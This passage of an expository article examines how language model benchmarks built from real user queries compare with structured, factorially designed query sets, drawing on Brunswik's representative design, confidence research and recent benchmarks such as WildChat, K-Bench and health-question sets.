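# Real user queries and structured queries in language model benchmarks: what each kind of test shows about real use

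## What the two kinds of benchmark are

A benchmark for a large language model is a fixed set of queries with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers, buyers and researchers use benchmarks to compare models or larger systems that contain them. Some benchmarks use queries that people have actually typed into a chatbot or sent to a help desk. Others use queries written for the benchmark by people or models, with chosen features such as length and wording varied according to a plan. Collected queries resemble real use, but failures on them are harder to explain than failures on planned queries, which may not resemble anyone's use.

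### Models, items and scores

*Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes a large language model as a neural network that learns from large collections of text to generate text by predicting what comes next. The model predicts one token, which is a word or part of a word, adds it to the text, and then uses the longer text to predict the next token. Developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's rankings of alternative answers. This process doesn't guarantee that an answer is true, so anyone who plans to rely on the model has to test it.

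Many systems add a search step, as in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where the system first finds documents relevant to the query and the model then answers from them. Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of documents. Türkoğlu cites an early experiment in which a system with a 2016 index of Wikipedia reached 70% accuracy on the world leaders of 2016 and 4% on those of 2018. A wrong answer from a RAG system may therefore come from the documents, the search or the model, and a single overall score does not show which.

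A benchmark item is one query plus whatever the scorer needs to judge the answer. For a university chatbot, an item might be a student's question and the web page that answers it. The score might be the share of questions for which the chatbot's search step returns the correct page in its first five results.

A real-query set is a benchmark whose items are queries that actual users asked. It may draw on logs, surveys or donated conversations. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) tested the search step of a chatbot at Warsaw University of Technology that answers students' questions about timetables, scholarships, syllabi and paperwork. They surveyed students for queries they had recently needed answered, and 89 students supplied 322 distinct ones, some as short as "Timetable?".

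Now suppose that a designer takes the request behind "Timetable?" and writes it four ways.

| | Vague | Precise |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Timetable? | Year 2 maths timetable, autumn |
| Long | Hello, I am trying to work out when and where my classes are, can you help me with that? | Could you please tell me where I can find the autumn timetable for second-year mathematics students? |

The features that the designer varies, here length and precision, are called factors. The levels of length are short and long, and each of the four combinations of length and precision is a cell. A benchmark built this way is a structured query set. If the chatbot finds the right page for the long precise version but misses it for the short precise one, length is the likely cause, because the two versions carry the same information. A failure on the student's own "Timetable?" is harder to explain, because the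 query is short and also leaves out the year, the subject and the semester, and any of these omissions might be the cause.

The designer's table doesn't show how many students write in each of the four ways, or how many want a timetable at all. Kucia and Gawlik could count the students' queries, and 27.0% were about class schedules.

### Where a query comes from, and whether its features vary by plan

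A test set can be neither a real-query set nor a structured one, because questions that don't come from users aren't always planned. Kucia and Gawlik's second set, for example, contained 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook generated from the faculty's documents. No student had asked these questions, and nobody had varied their features according to a plan, since the researchers used the tool's default interface. Every search configuration did far better on this set than on the students' queries.

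Designers can also plan a set of queries meant to sound like those of real users. These are usually user-style queries, which a person or a model writes to resemble what users ask, although nobody who needed the answer has asked them. *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (2025) describes a tool for making them. The tool's operator defines categories of questions and users and sets a probability for each question category. A language model then writes questions to match.

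*Evaluating Hybrid Retrieval Augmented Generation using Dynamic Test Sets* (2025), an entry to a RAG competition, gives an example of such a plan. The entrants set two levels of factuality (a specific fact or an open-ended answer), two of premise (with or without the user's background), four of phrasing (from short search queries to verbose questions), two of vocabulary (close to the documents' wording or far from it) and two of user expertise (expert or novice). These levels combine into 64 cells. The entrants generated 200 questions, an average of about three per cell, and assigned 80% of them to expert users. That left only about 40 questions for the 32 novice cells, too few to compare one cell with another.

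The builders of a planned set can draw on real use without taking their items from it. *hoBIT* (2026), which presents a chatbot for academic advising, reports 1,800 question-and-answer items that cover 60 student profiles, 10 advising categories and three query types. The builders consulted the logs of their live service, and a language model helped to write the items. Such a set may follow students' concerns closely, but its wording comes from the model.

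In other cases the designer systematically edits an existing query. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) changes one feature at a time, using a model to rewrite a query in a more casual style, turn it into a statement or a command, or add a grammatical error. The instructions for changing style and sentence type require the model to keep the meaning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) runs counterfactual experiments, which test whether a change to the prompt would alter the model's answer, and takes most of its prompts from WildChat, a corpus of real conversations between users and chatbots. The edited query is no longer one that anybody typed, but it keeps the need behind the original, which is often the hardest part for a designer to invent.

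Queries can be real to different degrees. *Derivation Prompting* (2026) drew 135 queries from past emails that students at the engineering school of the Universidad de la República had sent to an advice office. A language model first removed greetings, apologies and personal details. The queries therefore reflect the students' own needs, but in somewhat tidier text than they sent.

Queries generated to imitate users' can match real ones in average length but still include far fewer very short queries. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compares 1,000 logged queries from a working RAG system with three generated sets of the same size. Queries in the generated keyword-style set average 6.5 words, close to the 7.0 of the real queries. But 8.8% of the real queries are single words, compared with 0.2% of the keyword-style ones.

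### Ecological validity and construct validity

Two terms from psychology help to sort out what a score is good for. Ecological validity, in current usage, is how well a test's conditions and results carry over to the target use, meaning the users, tasks and conditions about which the benchmark is supposed to support conclusions. (Egon Brunswik, who coined the term, meant something narrower: the correlation between a perceptual cue and the object it indicates.)

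Ecological validity now covers two ideas, resemblance and prediction, and writers on language models tend to emphasize one or the other. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the extent to which a benchmark's setting reflects the complexity of actual use. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, define it as the extent to which test performance predicts behavior in real-world settings. The choice of definition affects how ecological validity is assessed. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, a review of cognitive testing in schizophrenia, observes that people assess resemblance by judgment, without empirical indicators. Assessing prediction requires data from both the test and real-world settings.

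Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, complain that researchers seldom define "real world" and often use the term to dismiss experiments they dislike. They propose that researchers instead name the particular context they are interested in. For the chatbot, that could be enrolled students of one faculty, typing into the chat window in the weeks before exams. One can at least check whether a query set fits a context this specific.

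Real queries alone do not make a benchmark match real use. Wang and colleagues divide ecological validity into the content that goes into the model, the task it performs and the context of the interaction. To test context separately, they sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks to seven systems through both the API (the programming interface by which other software reaches a model) and the chat window that ordinary users see. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The comparison is approximate because providers do not reveal exactly which version of a model answers in the chat window. Still, a benchmark that runs genuine student queries through an API reproduces the content of real use but not necessarily its context.

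Authored questions can also reflect real use to some extent. *AvalancheBench* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions about company data, uses authored questions that domain experts checked to make sure they reflect the tasks and data of real companies. The experts did not have to validate how often each kind of value occurs in the data. Experts can judge whether a question is plausible more easily than how often it comes up.

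Construct validity is how far a score is evidence about a construct, which is an ability or property that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning or factual reliability. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes an imagined coding benchmark that lacks construct validity even though its rankings barely change between runs. Its items come from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are those that had the site in their training data, so the scores measure memory of particular solutions.

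A test can have either kind of validity without the other. Kucia and Gawlik worked out what would happen if a chatbot ignored the question and always returned the same five most requested pages. On the students' queries with a known source page, this would put the right page in the top five 54.5% of the time, because so many students want the same few things. If students went on asking in the same proportions after launch, the rule would go on scoring about 54.5%, so the result carries over to use quite well. As evidence that the system understands queries, it is worthless. (On the generated questions, which range over many more pages, the same trick scores 23.3%.)

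The opposite kind of test set contains only long, precise questions, each with one correct page, and no page is the answer to many of them. A high score on this set is fair evidence that the system can find a document from a full description. The university learns little from it about how well the system serves students who type one word. The Stanford chapter gives a similar example from medicine, where a model might score 95% on textbook questions, but the score could still fail to predict how useful the model is in a clinic, where questions are noisier and the information may be ambiguous.

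### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues give the fullest count of how often published benchmarks attend to any of this. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with a language model cut them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read those and kept 445. To be included, an article had to introduce a new benchmark or substantially modify an old one.

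The reviewers recorded how closely each benchmark's task resembles a real application. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query to answer a question put in ordinary language. Partly real tasks appeared in 32.3%. In one of these, a model uses a mock website to carry out shopping requests collected from real people. Representative tasks appeared in 36.9%, and constructed tasks, such as questions about the beliefs of characters in an invented conversation, in 40.7%. A benchmark can fall into several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The "representative" category is broad enough to include exam-style science questions.

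Of the benchmarks, 55.2% used targeted sampling at least in part, meaning that their builders defined a space of tasks and deliberately picked items from it. Random sampling from such a space was used in 17.1%. Convenience sampling, which takes whatever dataset is at hand, was the only method in 12.3% and one of several in another 27.0%. These categories also overlap. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare results, so for most of them readers cannot easily tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance.

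The figures on realism and sampling are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and of the 30 questions in that check, they agreed least on realism (31.7%) and sampling (37.8%). The corpus also ends with 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. The review does not show how common real-query sets are. It counts benchmarks with items that authors wrote by hand (43.3%), took from earlier benchmarks (42.6%), drew from exams and other existing sources (38.2%) or generated with a model (31.2%), but it has no separate figure for queries from users.

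*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) provides newer but narrower evidence on that point. It compares climate benchmarks with real conversations between users and models, and finds that the benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while users more often wanted knowledge they could apply and structured explanations. Finding out whether other subjects show the same mismatch would take a similar comparison for each one.

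### Three jobs for a query set

People want three things from a benchmark besides a ranking. The first is difficulty calibration, which means placing items on a scale of difficulty and checking the scale against how systems perform. The query "Timetable?" may be hard for a search engine even if it looks easy to a student who knows which timetable is meant. The second is failure diagnosis, which means working out which feature of a query, or which step of a system, causes wrong answers. The university needs this to decide whether to rewrite its web pages, replace the search step or have the chatbot ask which year the student is in. The third is a consistency check, which tests whether a real-query set and a structured query set support the same conclusion. If one chatbot does better on the designer's four versions and another does better on the students' own queries, the university has to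 find out why before it picks either.

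## How psychology came to distinguish sampled from constructed test questions

Psychologists have debated since the 1940s whether to take test questions from life or construct them. Egon Brunswik started the debate by attacking the way nearly all psychologists designed experiments. He mostly studied perception, such as how people judge the sizes of objects, but his argument applies to any test made up of separate items, including benchmarks.

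### Brunswik's argument

People often have to judge something they can't observe from cues they can. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, illustrate this with a judge deciding on bail. The judge has to predict whether the defendant will abscond, using the charge, the defendant's age and whether the defendant has a permanent address. None of these cues is certain, since some people with no fixed address return to court and some with one do not. The cues also overlap. If men face certain charges more often than women, the defendant's sex and the charge carry some of the same information.

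Brunswik held that people learn from experience how far to trust each cue and which cues tend to occur together. When one cue is missing, they rely on another that usually occurs with it. A judge who knows nothing about a defendant's ties to the community may go by age instead, if the judge believes the two are related. How well someone judges therefore depends on how cues occur together in the environment where that person learned to judge.

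Experiments interfere with these relations. In the simplest kind, the experimenter varies one thing and holds the rest constant, which can make features vary together that vary separately in everyday life. In Brunswik's example, observers judge the sizes of objects that all stand at the same distance. At a fixed distance, a bigger object always casts a bigger image on the retina, so nobody can tell whether the observers are responding to the size of the object or the size of the image.

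A factorial experiment, which combines every level of one factor with every level of another, has the opposite fault. It makes all combinations equally common and so removes the correlations that people rely on. It may also include combinations that don't exist anywhere, such as a bail case in which a nineteen-year-old defendant has lived at the same address for twenty-five years. Brunswik concluded that people can't judge such cases in their ordinary way, and that the findings may hold only in what he called a "self-created ivory tower ecology".

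Hogarth (2005) adds in *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics* that the size of an effect in a factorial experiment may be a poor guide to its size outside the laboratory. Such an experiment can isolate what one variable does when nothing else changes, but elsewhere other things do change, often along with that variable.

Part of this argument applies to chatbots without any psychological assumptions. If a designer makes long, precise queries as common as one-word ones, the average score describes a mixture of queries that no group of students sends. Brunswik also claimed that odd combinations of features change how people make judgments. That claim applies to a model only if the model has learned from its training text which features usually occur together and relies on those patterns. Each system has to be tested to find out whether it does.

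### Sampling situations as well as people

Brunswik proposed representative design, in which researchers choose a set of test items that preserves how often features occur, and how they correlate, in the environment of interest. The surest way to do this is to draw the items at random from that environment. In systematic design, the usual practice, researchers vary selected features independently and hold others constant.

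Brunswik accused psychologists of a double standard because they took care to sample people but not the situations they put those people in. Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, gives an example in *Representative Design* (1998). To find out how accurately people judge one another's traits, experimenters would recruit fifty to several hundred people to judge the same person. They then reported how well people judge others in general, even though they had tested judgments of only one person. The habit may have lasted because of what textbooks taught. Of the 43 research methods textbooks that Dhami and colleagues examined, almost all stressed sampling participants, seven mentioned sampling test materials, and one explained representative design.

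Herbert Clark made a similar complaint about research on language in 1973. Experimenters took triplets of words such as "daisy", "flower" and "plant", and timed how quickly people confirmed sentences such as "A daisy is a flower" and "A daisy is a plant". They then generalized from the words they had chosen to language as a whole. Clark pointed out that if they chose only triplets of one kind, such as those whose middle word is more common than the last, they would find a large, reliable difference in timing that would be smaller in a fair sample. A benchmark that runs a model a thousand times on each of forty hand-picked queries has the same weakness, because the extra runs don't show how the model handles other queries.

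In 1944 Brunswik published a study that reversed the usual arrangement by sampling situations rather than people. An experimenter accompanied one student through her daily routine over four weeks, stopped her at random moments, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured the object. After 180 such interruptions, Brunswik could say how well this student judged sizes in her own surroundings, but not how well anyone else did. Brunswik conceded that the population of situations was still not clearly defined, because what the student looked at depended on her interests and mood.

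Few researchers wanted to work like this. Hammond proposed a less demanding version, in which the researcher measures the statistical properties of real cases and then builds artificial ones that share them. In one study of this kind, 21 highway engineers judged the safety of 40 highways from ten features, such as lane width. The researchers had taken the features and their correlations from highway records and videotapes. The same method could guide the writing of user-style queries. But Hammond's followers seldom used it. Dhami and colleagues found 42 studies in Brunswik's tradition that used invented cases. Of these, 33 combined the features factorially and three combined them in a representative way. None of the 33 discarded unrealistic cases. Most of these researchers had not measured the correlations in real cases, so they could not preserve them in the invented ones.

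### Overconfidence and the choice of questions

The best evidence that the choice of questions matters comes from research on confidence. In a typical experiment, people answer questions such as "Which city has more inhabitants, Hyderabad or Islamabad?" and say how sure they are, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. People were usually overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 80% of the time. Warnings and rewards did little to reduce this overconfidence, and many psychologists took it for a basic flaw in human reasoning.

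In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) suspected that the choice of questions made people look overconfident. They proposed that people who don't know an answer look for a cue, and that their confidence matches how reliable the cue has been in the past. This reliability is the cue's ecological validity, in Brunswik's original sense of the term. When the question is which of two cities is larger, ecological validity is the percentage of pairs in which the cue points to the larger city, counting only pairs that the cue tells apart. For large West German cities, having a team in the top soccer league had an ecological validity of 91%.

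A weaker cue is whether a city has one of the world's fifty busiest airports. Atlanta does and Baltimore does not, so someone might infer that Atlanta has more inhabitants. That inference is wrong, but among the fifty largest cities in the United States the cue is right 60% of the time. If it applies to 100 pairs of cities, a person who relies on it and is 60% confident each time gets 60 right and is perfectly calibrated. A quiz writer might then choose 50 of those pairs and, because surprising answers make good questions, include 30 in which the cue is wrong. The same person, reasoning in the same way and just as confident, would get 20 of the 50 right, or 40%, and look overconfident by 20 percentage points. A quiz writer who preferred obvious answers could just as easily make the person look underconfident.

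To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants and wrote a question for each of the 300 possible pairs. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered these and 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. A second experiment used 97 new students and a newly drawn sample of 21 cities.

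| Questions | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random city pairs, first experiment | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 |
| Selected general knowledge, first experiment | 52.9% | 66.7% | 13.8 |
| Random city pairs, second experiment | 75.3% | 78.1% | 2.8 |
| Selected general knowledge, second experiment | 56.2% | 71.6% | 15.4 |

The students also estimated how many questions they had answered correctly in each block of 50. On the general-knowledge questions in the first experiment, they were off by about one. On the city pairs, they underestimated by about nine, as if they expected trick questions, as in other quizzes, and had not noticed that there were none.

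To test whether the difference in topic explained the result, the researchers picked out 50 of the city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones. Overconfidence returned, which rules out topic as the explanation. Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that people are generally more overconfident on hard questions, and that the random city pairs were easier. The 50-question subset can't answer this objection, because it was chosen to match the difficulty of the general-knowledge questions.

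In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) compared people's confidence with their accuracy in 130 sets of data, 95 from selected questions and 35 from randomly sampled ones. Mean confidence was 73% for both kinds, but people got 64% of the selected questions right and 72% of the sampled ones. Overconfidence therefore averaged 9 points on the selected questions and 1 point on the sampled ones. Among hard sets matched at 65% correct, it was 10 points for the selected questions and 5 for the sampled ones.

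Griffin and Tversky were therefore partly right. Sampled questions produce some overconfidence when they are hard, although part of it comes from the answer scale. Nobody can state less than 50% confidence, so a group that gets half the answers right can look well calibrated or overconfident but never underconfident. Selection still has an effect after matching, but the 5-point gap is a rough estimate of its size because the studies in the review also differed in other ways.

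Hindsight bias, the belief that one knew the answer all along, similarly depends on how questions are chosen. In an experiment by Anders Winman, participants learned the answers to questions such as whether Egypt or Bulgaria has the higher life expectancy, and then said which answer they would have chosen. With selected questions, 14 of 20 participants were more accurate in hindsight than beforehand, compared with 3 of 20 when the countries were randomly sampled.

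People picked these questions because they seemed suitable for a quiz, and didn't vary their features systematically as in a factorial design. The confidence studies are therefore good evidence against generalizing from scores on hand-picked questions, but they don't show that systematically designed questions mislead in the same way.

### Comparisons with factorial cases

The closest evidence comes from nine studies that Dhami and colleagues collected. Each compared how people weigh information in realistic cases and in constructed ones, most of which were factorial. Six studies reported a difference and three did not.

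In one of the six, 18 judges in San Diego set bail for invented defendants whose four features varied factorially. Three of the features had a statistically detectable effect on the amount. When the researchers watched five of the same judges set bail in 105 real cases, only one feature had a detectable effect. The invented cases may have made the judges attend to things they ignore in court. But some features could have influenced the judges in the real cases without being detected, because the features were strongly correlated there and their effects were hard to separate statistically.

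In another of the six, livestock experts appeared to use 9 to 11 features when they rated 64 pigs described on paper, but fewer than three when they rated only eight pigs in photographs. A regression on eight pigs cannot establish the separate effects of nine features.

Two other studies suggest that constructed cases can be good enough. In one, business students rating cars weighted two features differently when the features varied independently than when they varied in a plausible pattern, but both sets of ratings predicted the students' later choices equally well. In the other, 19 labor arbitrators gave the comparable features of invented police disputes the same order of importance as in their past decisions on real teachers' disputes. In the perception of objects and scenes, Brunswik's own field, the few direct comparisons have found little or no difference between sampled and constructed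 cases.

On this evidence, Brunswik was right that a factorial design can change the result, but nobody can predict when it will. The nine studies used different methods and analyses, and Dhami and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from them.

### The case for artificial experiments

Many experimenters replied that they had never meant to generalize from their test materials. Douglas Mook made the best-known version of this argument in 1983. He argued that a theory predicts what should happen in the laboratory, and an experimenter can test those predictions there, however odd the conditions. Suppose a vendor claims that its search step returns the same page however politely a query is worded. If a designer adds three lines of courtesies to a query and the search returns a different page, the claim is false, whether or not any student writes that way.

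An artificial experiment can also show that something is possible, even if it seldom happens, which matters a good deal when the possibility is a dangerous mistake. Mook also argues that artificiality may sometimes strengthen a generalization. If a chatbot fails on a query from which the designer has removed every complication, the complications can't explain the failure. Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1983) argued similarly in *Beyond External Validity* that when consumer research aims to test a theory, generalizing beyond the experiment matters less than other kinds of validity.

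Some discoveries even depend on unnatural conditions. As long as an animal's daily rhythm of activity matches the cycle of daylight, an observer can't tell whether the animal has an internal clock. Researchers had to move animals into artificial surroundings to find out.

The dispute was fiercest over memory. In 1978 the psychologist Ulric Neisser told a conference that decades of laboratory work on memory had produced few discoveries and neglected the questions that matter to people. Banaji and Crowder (1989), in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, answered with a parable in which chemists face the same criticism and are urged to study chemistry in daily life. They asked readers to imagine astronomy with only the naked eye, biology without tissue cultures and physics without vacuums. These sciences advanced because researchers created conditions that don't occur in everyday life. Banaji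 and Crowder also denied that researchers study a different, lesser kind of memory in the laboratory. They argued that people who recall a list of syllables are recalling something that happened to them, so virtually every such study since the 1880s has been about personal experience.

The comparison with physics is strongest where a theory can be used to predict what will happen in open air from results in a vacuum. Engineers, for example, can calculate how air resistance will affect a falling object. Psychologists had no comparable theory for predicting ordinary remembering from experiments with lists of nonsense syllables, and Hogarth thinks relying on the syllables misled them for years. Someone who retells a good story rebuilds it from its characters, events and meaning rather than reciting it word for word, and nonsense syllables have none of these.

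Hammond thought the dispute with researchers who say they don't want to generalize had reached an impasse, and asked only that authors state which side they are on. This is a fair request to make of benchmark designers too. Mook's defense covers a designer who reports that length alone can make a search fail, but not one who goes on to say what share of students will get a wrong answer.

A lifelike setting does not guarantee that a result will generalize. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), which draws on experiments about aggression, argues that generalization depends more on what the situation means to the participants than on whether the room looks lifelike. On this view, finding out whether a result holds elsewhere requires a second set of observations.

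Jörg Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage used both sampled and constructed questions in a study that Dhami and colleagues cite to argue that the two kinds serve different purposes. Participants saw groups of four companies and had to choose the one with the highest profit, using facts such as share capital and number of employees. The researchers wanted to know which of eight strategies people follow. They first drew 30 groups at random from real companies. On these, any two strategies predicted the same choice 92% of the time on average, and each strategy matched between 79% and 83% of participants' choices, so the researchers could not tell which one people were using. They then picked 30 groups on which the strategies disagreed. On these, the strategies matched between 33% and 66% of choices, and the researchers could see that people tended to switch to a simpler strategy under time pressure.

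But the average match fell from 81% to 51% in the second set, so anyone who had seen only those hand-picked groups would have badly underestimated how well these strategies describe people's choices.

### What "ecological validity" came to mean

Few psychologists adopted representative design, but many used Brunswik's other term, "ecological validity," in the broader sense now common. Hammond found this ironic and sad, because people who had never accepted representative design were now demanding something like it under the wrong name.

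Holleman and colleagues find researchers applying the new meaning of ecological validity to stimuli, tasks, settings, results, theories and even data. They consider "real world" too vague and propose naming a particular context instead. This returns to Brunswik's method, which began by specifying the conditions to which a researcher wants to generalize. They take an example from Urie Bronfenbrenner, who studied child development. A laboratory is a suitable place to learn how young children react to a strange situation, because the laboratory is strange to them, but it may be a poor place to learn how they behave at home. Calling an experiment realistic or artificial therefore doesn't establish whether it suits the question being studied.

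The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on ecological validity is more accepting of the change in meaning, on the grounds that ideas evolve. It is more critical of researchers who treat ecological validity as a requirement to check off in their own work.

Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and "Ecological Validity"*, defends both senses of the term. Martin Orne, a psychologist who studied how experiments affect their participants, had adapted it to mean generalization beyond the laboratory. Kihlstrom considers this use legitimate because how well the cues in an experiment predict the facts determines how well the experiment generalizes. The airport cue, for example, is right for 60% of pairs among large American cities but only 40% in the imaginary quiz, and that drop is the only reason the quiz misrepresents the person's judgment. The connection between the two senses is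 harder to see when the items stay the same and only the setting changes, as in Wang and colleagues' comparison of an API with a chat window.

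## Building a benchmark from real users' queries

The builder of a real-query set first has to decide whose queries count, which means naming a particular context, as Holleman and colleagues advise. The builder then obtains queries, removes private data and duplicates, draws a sample, works out how to score the answers and decides whether to publish the set. Each step drops some queries, so the finished set can differ considerably from what users type, even if every query in it is genuine.

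### Naming the target use

One way to define the target use is to ask the people concerned. Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, held a day-long workshop with 23 people who work in or study journalism. A survey beforehand asked how important it was to test models on various tasks and values. The organizers used the ratings and earlier research to pick six uses of AI, including summarization and fact-checking, and six values, including accuracy and timeliness. Groups of three or four spent 90 minutes on a single use or value, discussing how it had come up in their work and how they would test a model on it. The groups had trouble turning specific tasks into something measurable and matching metrics to journalists' values.

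A log can't replace this kind of discussion because it records what people typed, not what would have satisfied them. But a workshop doesn't show how often journalists do each task. The organizers also invited people who already had experience with generative AI. Only three of the 23 participants were reporters by job title, while five worked at academic institutions, so their priorities may differ from a typical newsroom's.

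### Obtaining the queries

Companies that run chatbots have enormous logs but seldom share them, so Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected their own data for *WildChat*. They gathered a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to be recorded. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) dates these conversations to between April 2023 and May 2024. Many later benchmarks and studies use this corpus.

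WildChat's offer attracted some people more than others. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots to write stories, suggests that WildChat's users may be unusually comfortable with technology, and that some may have wanted to try forbidden prompts anonymously. Nobody can measure this skew without comparable data from chatbot companies.

Users' queries also vary by product. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected conversations with models that can search the web, reports an average prompt length of 57.1, compared with 594.9 in WildChat. People who want to look something up write less than people who want a document edited. WildChat's queries are real, but a benchmark built from them would test a search product on the wrong kind of query.

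Most recent benchmarks use logs from a single product. *UXBench* (2026) uses more than 70,000 interactions with a Chinese assistant, from users who had joined a program for sharing their logs, so it too depends on volunteers. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *K-Bench* by using all of the roughly 18,000 logged sessions of K-Dense Web, their company's AI agent for scientists. The terms of service allow this, but the company didn't ask users individually or tell them about the study. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) built *RealClawBench* from logs of OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands for software developers. All the sessions came from employees of one organization, who may work on similar projects and have similar habits.

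### Removing private data and duplicates

People put names, passwords and medical details into their queries. Brueckner and colleagues sent users' requests and attached files to nine outside model providers without removing these details or changing anything else. They used settings that prevented the providers from keeping the data. Because the queries still contain private information, the researchers can't publish them.

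*MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, takes the opposite approach and includes no original user queries. Its builders discarded queries with sensitive content, studied the topics and structure of the rest, and had a model write new ones. They intended to preserve the complexity of the originals, but they also balanced the 65 new queries across easy, medium and hard tiers. That balance matches the originals only if users ask hard questions about as often as easy ones.

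Lv and colleagues replaced private names and paths, had people review every task for privacy, and rejected any task that they couldn't make safe without changing its meaning. A filter like this removes some kinds of request more than others. It will probably reject a question that depends on a confidential contract, but it will keep one about how to sort a list.

Duplicate queries are hard to handle because they can come from one program or from many people. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which trains models to imitate users, found that a single prompt template accounted for as many as 81,196 WildChat conversations. Removing near-duplicates cut the corpus to 384,336 conversations. A template used that often is probably the work of a program, and leaving it in would let one user outweigh tens of thousands of others. But if forty students each type "Timetable?", the repetition shows how common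 the question is, and a builder who keeps only one copy loses that information.

Some near-duplicates also come from one person trying again. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* traced edited prompts back to their earlier versions, and in 94.2% of these cases the earlier version was in a different conversation. Two conversations in a sample may therefore be attempts at the same task, and deleting one removes the evidence that the first attempt didn't satisfy the user.

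### Sampling at random or selecting for difficulty

Brueckner and colleagues drew 200 sessions uniformly at random and kept the first message of each, word for word, with its attachments. They then dropped 22 sessions that at least one of the nine models under test didn't complete, mostly because a provider's safeguards led to a refusal. This let them compare all nine models on the same 178 tasks, but the benchmark doesn't cover requests near the limits of what providers allow.

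Earlier benchmark builders usually wanted hard queries. *WildBench* (2024) contains 1,024 tasks from WildChat, chosen for diversity and difficulty. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes Arena-Hard, which was built with an automated method that selects prompts for seven qualities. The prompts came from WildChat and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena-Hard's builders judged it by how clearly it separates models and how well its rankings match those from visitors' votes. The rankings agreed 98.6%, and testing each model cost $20.

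Suppose that nine in ten students ask a chatbot for something that every chatbot can find. Those queries don't help to rank the chatbots, so a builder who wants a low-cost ranking has good reason to leave them out. But the scores then describe only the remaining tenth of use, and a university that read them as success rates would think all the chatbots much worse than they are.

Selecting clear, self-contained queries tends to raise scores. In K-Bench, the share of attempts that a majority of the judges called fully successful was 50.7% when the request had no attached files and 35.6% when it had at least one. All nine models also scored lower on the longest quarter of requests than on the shortest. A benchmark limited to short requests without attachments would have produced higher scores for the same models.

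### What six health benchmarks contain

Few builders report what their benchmarks contain after this selection, so Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, examined six public benchmarks of health questions. Of the 20,034 queries, they removed 1,327 that seemed to come from health professionals and coded the other 18,707 on 16 fields. These fields cover the context (such as the patient's age group and whether the query includes test results), the topic and what the person wanted. The language model GPT-5.2 did most of the coding. A second model agreed with 90.0% of its labels on one of the benchmarks, and two physicians who reviewed 80 queries found 97% of the labels reasonable.

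Few queries were aimed at managing a chronic disease (5.5%) or at preventive care (2.7%), and few included laboratory results (5.2%) or text copied from medical records (0.6%). Malaria came up 39 times and tuberculosis 25 times. Only 73 queries mentioned suicidal thoughts. Of these, 62 were posts from a medical forum and just nine came from the newer benchmarks, which include the conversations that most resemble chatbot use.

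The evidence that these shares are too low is weaker than the counts. Rajkomar and colleagues compared the queries mainly with visits to doctors' offices in the United States, where chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits and prevention for 23%. But people may not ask a chatbot about the same things they see a doctor for. Someone with well-controlled diabetes may visit a clinic four times a year and never ask a chatbot about it, while someone with an embarrassing rash may ask a chatbot and never see a doctor. Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is approximate.

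They also cite a more relevant source, an analysis of over 500,000 health conversations on Microsoft Copilot. Nearly 20% of those conversations were about a person's own symptoms or managing a condition. In the six benchmarks, symptom checking and chronic disease management together make up about 30% of queries. The two studies define their categories differently, but this comparison gives no sign that the benchmarks generally have too few of these queries.

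The figures on age have a similar problem. Only 4.6% of the queries came from or concerned people over 65, but the coders could infer age only from the query, so they probably counted older people who didn't mention their age as standard adults. Also, not all of the six benchmarks contain real queries. One has 5,000 conversations with simulated users, and two others consist of 3,271 prompts that researchers built from synthetic case studies of sleep and fitness.

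The argument about suicidal thoughts doesn't depend on any of these comparisons. A chatbot that responds badly to a message about suicidal thoughts can do great harm, even if people rarely send such messages, and a few examples can't show that it responds well to them.

### How much a random sample can show

If a builder draws n queries at random and a system fails on a proportion p of them, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the failure rate among all the queries is

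p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

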